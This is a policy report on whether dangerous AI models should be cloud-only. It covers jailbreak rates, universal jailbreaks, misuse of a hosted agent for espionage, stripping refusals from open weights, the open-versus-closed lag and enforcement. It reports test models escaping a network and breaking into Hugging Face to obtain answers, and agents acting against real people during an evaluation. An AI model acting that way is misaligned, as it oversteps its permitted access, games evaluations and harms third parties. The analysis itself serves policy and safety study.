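OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it should refuse.) According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from automated attackers that OpenAI instructed to beat earlier models, so older models do worse on them than they would in ordinary use. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's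 training. The tests also leave out the classifiers that run in the public service, so they measure only one layer of the service's safeguards.

The best outside evidence on complete systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

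The effort needed to break safeguards had risen sharply, though. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the testers often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past. The difficulty of breaking a model depended on how much work the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to break.

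The seven-hour figure may not remain a good guide. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could replace some of the expert's time. However, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. That is encouraging, but less serious jailbreaks or undiscovered ones may still exist.

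### Identity checks, bans and repair

A refusal rate describes a single attempt, but attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, the share that got through in OpenAI's test, and the provider bans the account after one failed attempt in five. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 32% chance of succeeding before losing the account:

0.085 / (1 − 0.915 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32

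If the attacker can open three accounts in turn, the chance of success rises to about 68%, and with unlimited attempts it would be almost certain. The ban rate in this example is invented, but it illustrates why the effectiveness of bans depends on identity checks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often banned users return under another name.

OpenAI has added a measure between full access and a ban. When OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests, and the company's monitoring covers more context. This could slow a misuser whom the company suspects but cannot identify. However, an honest security engineer whose work looks suspicious also gets a less useful model.

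Efforts to fix jailbreaks are easier to document. OpenAI retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and has a team on call 24 hours a day to deal with new ones.

### What the filters cost legitimate users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says this let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise filter. In August, Anthropic reported that after it rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, biology queries in its tests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't report how many the filter missed.

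Fable 5 still hands requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. Natural20, a newsletter, relayed Anthropic's launch figure that fallbacks occur in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about virology, and a virologist could run into the filter every day.

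A filter that passes misusers to a weaker model doesn't cut them off completely either. It keeps the strongest capability from them, but they still get whatever help the weaker model will provide. When Fable 5 came out, CyberScoop pointed out that users redirected to Claude Opus 4.8 would still get impressive, though not unique, help with hacking.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the most detailed public case of misuse of a hosted model, the provider's safeguards failed but its investigation succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers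 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators could not trust all the results, because the model overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

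Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began building tools to spot such attacks earlier.

Supporters of cloud serving emphasize that somebody other than the attackers could see what was happening. The group's other tools were mostly open-source security programs, so the model was the main part of the operation that an outsider could switch off. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, each victim would have had to detect the intrusion for itself, and probably nobody would have linked the attacks on the 30 targets.

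The case also counts against relying on hosted safeguards to prevent harm. Claude's training and filters did not stop the group from breaking in, and Anthropic banned the accounts only afterwards. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. The company also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying, and banning accounts would not remove those teams from the networks. The small number of intrusions does not show that the safeguards worked, since some attacks may have failed because the targets were well defended or the model made mistakes.

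One case is weak evidence of how often monitoring works, because the public hears only about the misuse that companies catch. Anthropic has continued to catch misuse. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and research about it, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. That number could reflect good detection, a lot of misuse, or both. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so a group it bans may continue with another company's model.

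### Programmes for vetted users

Providers try to limit the drawbacks of strict filters by loosening them for people they have checked. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber do this for defenders. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic now opens Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI is more cautious with Astra's advanced hacking abilities, which it planned to give first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

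Biologists face stricter conditions. OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a biology research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also runs a separate scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. In describing the scheme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models. By then, however, it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models.

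The published results concern benefits, such as the software flaws found through Glasswing. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users misuse their access, so it is hard to judge whether the vetting is too strict or too lax. Vetted cloud access does have one clear advantage over giving trusted users the weights, because a provider can cancel a stolen login.

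Vetting works badly in an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the break-in of July 2026, when safeguards on hosted models had already delayed the investigation. A defender who wants to rely on a hosted model has to apply before an incident. Vetting can also exclude competent people. Under OpenAI's biology rules, a competent researcher without an institutional affiliation would not qualify.

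### How open-weight models compare

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can train it to refuse most harmful requests, though this also leads it to turn down some harmless ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. OpenAI's 91.5% comes from a different, deliberately hostile test, so comparing the two figures does not show which model is safer.

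AISI found that once an open-weight model is released, basic techniques can cheaply remove its trained refusals, and users can turn off any additional filters. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Someone who wants an unrestricted model can therefore download one without knowing how to remove refusals. Some open-weight models need little alteration. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting but not permanent protection.

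In AISI's comparison, testers broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones, but hosted models from less careful providers took about as long to break as open-weight models. A cloud-only rule that moved a model from a download site to a badly protected service would let the provider monitor and ban users, but it might do little to stop the first harmful answer. The rule would have to set minimum standards for safeguards as well as hosting to give the protection its supporters expect. Those standards would also have to cover hosted fine-tuning, since AISI warns that letting customers retrain a hosted model can open weaknesses that are hard to fix.

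### How much harm there is to prevent

Safeguards can only prevent harm that the model would otherwise have helped to cause. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment in a biology laboratory on how much models help. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

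Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeeded with the internet alone, as in the trial, about 87 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range from 45 to 155.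 The novices also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so someone acting alone would probably be less likely to succeed.

The trial suggests that keeping mid-2025 models away from novices would have prevented little biological harm. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also did not test trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

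Other results are less reassuring, although most concern work on a computer. AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study with eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI agents matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks requiring creativity.

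A high score on such tests does not always mean that a model will help people in the laboratory. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But participants in the trial could use o3, and it did not noticeably help them finish. Still, Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that they could not find elsewhere. No laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested a model of that generation.

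The harm from hacking is easier to show. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, in a simulated attack on a company, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack over 18 months. A full attempt cost about £65. By July 2026 the strongest closed models, tested without safeguards, could finish a 32-step exercise in six or seven attempts out of ten. According to the paper, however, the real campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Better basic security would have stopped some of those attacks whichever model the attackers used.

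Safeguards are therefore strongest in biology, although there is stronger evidence of harm from hacking. AISI's seven-hour result was for biology, where it remains uncertain whether models give novices real-world help, but where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Hacking has had actual victims, but safeguards against it are harder to make precise because attackers and defenders send such similar requests. A cloud-only rule for exploit writing would probably prevent more incidents in the next few years than one for biology. The biology rule would be more like insurance against a rare disaster, and its value would depend on whether newer models help with laboratory work as much as with work on a computer.

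### Accidents inside the developer's own systems

Hosting does not contain a model before its release. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an internal test at OpenAI, which had reduced its models' refusals and left its production classifiers off to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software on the test network, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know who was behind it until OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

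OpenAI believes that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack, but developers and evaluators have to switch such safeguards off to learn what a model can do. AISI has since disclosed its own incident, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a hacking evaluation. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on containment. A cloud-only rule would have the same weakness unless lawmakers added requirements for internal testing, such as isolated networks and monitoring that can stop a running model.

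## How long a restriction holds when others publish similar models

A national rule can keep a capability in the cloud only until somebody outside its reach publishes a similar model. The delay lasts from the day a developer would otherwise have released the weights to the day people can download an equivalent from someone else. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 as a hosted model in June 2026, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The two are about equally good at attacking simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If Anthropic had wanted to publish Mythos 5's weights in June, a ban would have delayed open access to that level of hacking ability by about five months.

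The same ban might achieve nothing if applied to a developer further behind. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Ergo 323 points on an index of general ability, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, blocking its release would have kept little from attackers.

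### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score, finding the first closed model that reached it, and counting the time between the two releases. The result depends on which tests they use.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and has a separate index for hacking. Barry used the hacking index to place GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looks for the closed model most similar in ability to the one it is testing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking.

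AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest could be done by a technical person without security training, and the hardest called for an expert with ten years' experience. In the other, models had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Its report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), arrives at a figure close to Epoch AI's.

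| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The leaders from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | The leaders up to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
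| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out |

The lag shows no clear sign of disappearing. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since then. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

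All these figures have biases. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, which could favour closed models because testers usually run more of them. AISI did not use special techniques to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The gap could also be underestimated, because it is measured from when a closed model becomes available, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

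Researchers can measure the lag only after an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, but a lawmaker needs to know how long it will take somebody to publish a model as good as today's best closed one. That could take longer than past lags if today's best model is an unusually large advance. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that others did not take much longer than usual to match it.

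The lag can also be much shorter for one part of a dangerous capability than for another. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in targeted tests of finding flaws, GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos within days of its release. Yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to be well below that of the strongest closed American models. A restriction on finding flaws would therefore have gained almost no time in June 2026, while one on complete attacks would have gained several months.

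### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, but far behind the best closed models.

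One test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model starts by reaching the faulty code and making it crash. It then tries to read and write the program's memory at will and to control what the program does next. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

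The other test was The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | About 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

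*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American models' average score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 failed to achieve code execution. Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for the earlier steps.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. No provider can ban the user of a downloaded model, so an attacker could try again after each failure. With a one-in-ten chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. In a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

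The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

The results were also preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their usual exercises, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is very uncertain. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

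### The stronger open models that followed

Kimi K3 did not remain the best open-weight model at hacking for long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 itself, but the score is more credible because the company's figure for the older GLM-5.2 matches the one that the two government bodies found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

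GLM-5.3 has also turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, in an October 2026 experiment that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who have not yet received the update. The model produced exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once.

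AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks, this time with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show that Kimi is better. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it.

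Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. Without this step, the model might have been even better at hacking. Still, the result fits Anthropic's experience with Opus 5, whose hacking ability rose along with its general ability.

Both new models are improved versions of models that were already public. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and got every gain from further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the last phase of training. This limits what a rule on new releases can do. If China had forbidden Z.ai to publish GLM-5.3, anyone with enough skill and computing power could still have downloaded GLM-5.2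 and tried to improve it in the same way. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only about two months after GLM-5.2, although an outsider without its training methods would probably have taken longer.

#### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Five months may be enough to find many old flaws in a piece of software, but the blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, says the hard part that remains is deploying the fixes. Jyn also argues that the release of a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-flash, means the defenders' programmes are running out of time. Publishing a fix can also help an attacker, as the Firefox experiment showed. A delay therefore helps a company that updates its machines within days more than a hospital or factory that takes a year.

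### Why large public models still run mostly on rented machines

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs hardware that can run it. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone fill 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing, and a company that wants to give many people fast answers needs even more processors. Kimi K3.1 Pro is similar in size.

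At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each, 18 processors would cost about $1,300 a day. A criminal gang could afford that for a while, but paying a company that already runs the model for many customers would be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

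Most people who use a very large open-weight model will probably use it on someone else's servers. A company that runs the model for its customers can apply the usual safeguards for hosted models. A company that only rents out servers may know only who the customer is and how much computing they use, because the customer installs the model and sends it the prompts. A rule for cloud companies would need to cover both services, and server rental would be much harder to monitor.

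In an interview for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a senior engineer at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, said that publishing the weights of such large models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States, the one country that has enough, already has stronger models. This may be a fair point about threats to a large state, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a single company, because an attacker needs to run only one copy, and AISI's successful attacks cost less than a restaurant meal for two.

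Smaller models weaken the argument further. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 372 gigabytes, which fits on five processors. A gang could buy one server with eight processors, put it in an office and never deal with a cloud company. GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2, scored much higher on ExploitBench than the larger Kimi K3.

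Running such a model on a home computer is harder, because a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits, less than 2% of Kimi K3's. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still held and applied to hacking, a model as capable as Mythos 5 could run on a gaming computer by about June 2027. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the finding is more than a year old and a small model that does well on general tests may still fail at a long attack. Even so, attackers would probably gain access through data centres after about five months and on their own computers some months later, and the rule's protection would weaken each time.

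### Where governments could enforce a rule

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The June order against Anthropic worked because one company ran the service and could switch it off worldwide within hours. Cheung and Wang write that the US government currently has no legal tool for controlling published weights, and that Chinese legal scholars have noticed this. Even with such a tool, the government would have to act on the companies that distribute the files, rent out computers or make chips.

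#### Download sites and cloud companies

To enforce a ban on models that fail safety tests, MacCarthy would rely on download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because American law can reach them all.

Removing a model from the main download sites would stop many casual users. It would work less well against people who already had a copy or knew someone who did. The sites would also have to recognise altered versions under new names. Cheung and Wang cite a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

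MacCarthy's argument about cloud companies is strongest for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few criminals could run at home. It weakens as models with the same ability become small enough to run on a single server, and it would fail for one that ran on a gaming computer. The argument also depends on the attacker using an American company. Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service, so an American ban on hosting the model would not by itself cut off a gang in another country.

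#### Chips

Limits on chip exports slow the development of new models more than they prevent the use of existing ones, because training a frontier model takes far more processors than running it. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

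Two years is much longer than the lag in any of the published tests. One possible explanation is that American companies have private models far ahead of those they sell. Another is that Chinese developers make up for some of the missing computing with better methods or by learning from American models. Either way, a shortage of chips has not prevented Chinese companies from publishing models within months of rival closed models. Chip controls can also do little to stop an attacker who needs only five or 18 processors, especially since smugglers have moved far larger numbers.

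#### Learning from a hosted model's answers

Hosting a model protects its weights, but a rival can still train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. A cloud-only service could therefore help a rival produce an open-weight model that makes the restriction obsolete.

If a provider limits each account to 1,000 answers a day, a rival that needs a million answers would take almost three years with one account but only ten days with 100. As with bans for misuse, the limit works only if the provider can tell that the same organisation is behind all the accounts.

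Stricter limits on access to the dangerous capability itself could help more. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at writing exploits than American models. Ordinary answers would teach a model a lot about programming but include few working exploits, because the provider's filters block most of them. If a hosted model provided exploits only to vetted defenders, rivals would have fewer to copy.

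This would slow rivals down without stopping them, because developers can also train a model through practice on tasks, which doesn't require answers from an American model. Moonshot credits the improvements in Kimi K3.1 Pro to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 through practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios.

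#### Theft

A thief who copied a closed model's weights and published them would end the restriction immediately. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 would take only about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A spy agency would be more likely to keep the weights to itself, so the restriction would still hold for everyone else. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese officials, at meetings with leading AI companies, raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

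#### Copies and publishers abroad

The main objection to MacCarthy's plan is Tony Peng's point about bad actors abroad. MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperation, above all with China, on a narrow set of shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He notes that American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres and networks that distribute child sexual abuse images.

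He would also let a model, open or closed, into the American market only if its developer followed American safety rules. There is some evidence that this would matter to Chinese companies. Cheung and Wang quote a director at Zhipu who said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". But China has other reasons to support open weights. They let its government, banks and armed forces run models offline, and they help its chipmakers design chips for those models. These benefits might outweigh the loss of American customers.

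Cooperation between China and the United States would also come too late to restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November. An agreement would have to cover the next, more dangerous generation of models to be of much use.

China might restrict those models for its own reasons. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a meeting in which the Commerce Ministry discussed curbing foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The strictest option was barring public release. One Chinese scholar has proposed a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The current draft of the export catalogue, however, would give open releases an automatic licence.

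The effect of a Chinese ban would depend on who else kept publishing. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Without Chinese models, the best would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, which matched the level of 177 days earlier. A ban by China alone would thus have lengthened open-weight models' lag in general ability from about three months to six, while a ban by the United States alone would not have changed it.

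## Who gains and who loses in the market

A cloud-only rule would reduce the number of companies that can sell a covered model. Any company with enough processors can offer an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. The developer of a closed model, however, decides who may sell it. Closed developers would probably gain most from a rule that stopped their rivals from publishing weights. Independent hosts and start-ups that adapt open models would probably lose most. Their losses would depend on whether anyone other than the developer can host a covered model, and on how many general-purpose models the rule treats as dangerous.

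### Why open-weight models sell for less

Suppose a host spends 20 cents on computing to process a million tokens with an open-weight model. If it charges a dollar, competitors can win its customers by charging 50 cents, or 30. Competition pushes the price towards the running cost, because none of these hosts paid to train the model. The developer of a closed model has to recover the cost of training, and it can charge more because its customers cannot get the same model elsewhere for less.

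Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to more than 60 hosts. From May to September 2025, they recorded each model's daily use and each host's price for it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, had 16 hosts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had two, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Weighted by use, the average price that summer was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open models.

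Competition between hosts explains only part of that gap. The averages compare different models, and the open ones scored about 10% lower on a test of graduate-level science. Among open models, those with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Extra sellers don't bring a model's price down if the developer sets it. OpenRouter listed five offers for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one from Anthropic, one from Amazon and three from regional versions of Google's service, all at the same price.

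Under a certified-host rule, a certified cloud company could legally run a covered model, but only the developer could supply the weights. If the law left the terms to the developer, ten certified hosts might all charge the same price. To keep the price competition that open weights create, the law would have to make developers license their models to every certified host on equal terms. Some developers might do this voluntarily. Moonshot, for instance, could give the next Kimi model to any certified host for free, much as it now gives its weights to everyone.

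### How each group would fare

The table assumes that the rule covers a model with many ordinary commercial uses as well as a dangerous one.

| Group | Developer-only rule | Certified-host rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers | Gain: they face fewer cheap rivals | Gain less if rivals license their models widely |
| Large cloud providers | Mixed: they cannot sell other companies' covered models, but they rent machines to the developers | Gain: they can afford certification and already have the customers |
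| Independent hosts | Lose the covered models altogether | Keep them only with certification and a licence from the developer |
| Chip and server makers | Sell to fewer and more powerful buyers | Keep some of the smaller buyers |
| Start-ups that adapt open models | Depend on what the developer charges and allows | Can choose between hosts, if the hosts offer fine-tuning |
| Business customers | Have one seller for each model | Have several sellers, perhaps with one price |

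How much closed developers would gain depends on whether cheap open models hold down closed models' prices. Nagle and Yue think this is likely but could not demonstrate it. In their five months of data, prices within each model family hardly moved, even though OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss during that time. These steady prices do not rule out pressure from open models, because closed developers may have responded by launching cheaper models instead of cutting existing prices.

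Independent hosts such as Together AI and Groq are in the weakest position because they mostly run other companies' open-weight models. They compete on speed and price, which would not help them if they could not get the weights.

Nvidia, which signed the July letter in defence of open weights, sells processors to almost everyone who runs a large model. Under a cloud-only rule, cloud providers would still need processors to answer requests, so total demand might not fall much. But Amazon and Google, which design their own chips, would do more of the buying. Companies that make servers for offices and private data centres have more to lose, because customers who cannot get the weights have no reason to buy machines to run them.

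Losing access to a model's weights can raise two costs for start-ups. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study, distinguishes the fee a start-up pays for each use of a model from the cost of adapting the model to its product. Openness reduces the cost of adaptation. Suppose a start-up earns 10 cents for each legal document it checks and pays 4 cents for the model. If the fee rises to 8 cents, its margin falls from 6 cents to 2. If the developer also stops offering fine-tuning, the start-up may be unable to make its product good enough to sell, whatever the fee.

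A company's model supplier may also be its competitor. Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, uses Chinese open-weight models. If a developer-only rule covered every model good enough for programming, Anysphere would have to buy from companies that could sell similar tools themselves. A certified-host rule would help only if at least one good model came from a developer that had no rival product or had to license the model to everyone.

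### How fixed costs favour large hosts

Some of the cost of hosting a dangerous model does not depend on how many people use it. The host needs staff on call to investigate misuse, servers that can resist a spy agency, and regular audits. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total, so suppose that it is $20 million a year:

- A host that handles 10 billion requests a year pays 0.2 cents per request ($20 million ÷ 10 billion).
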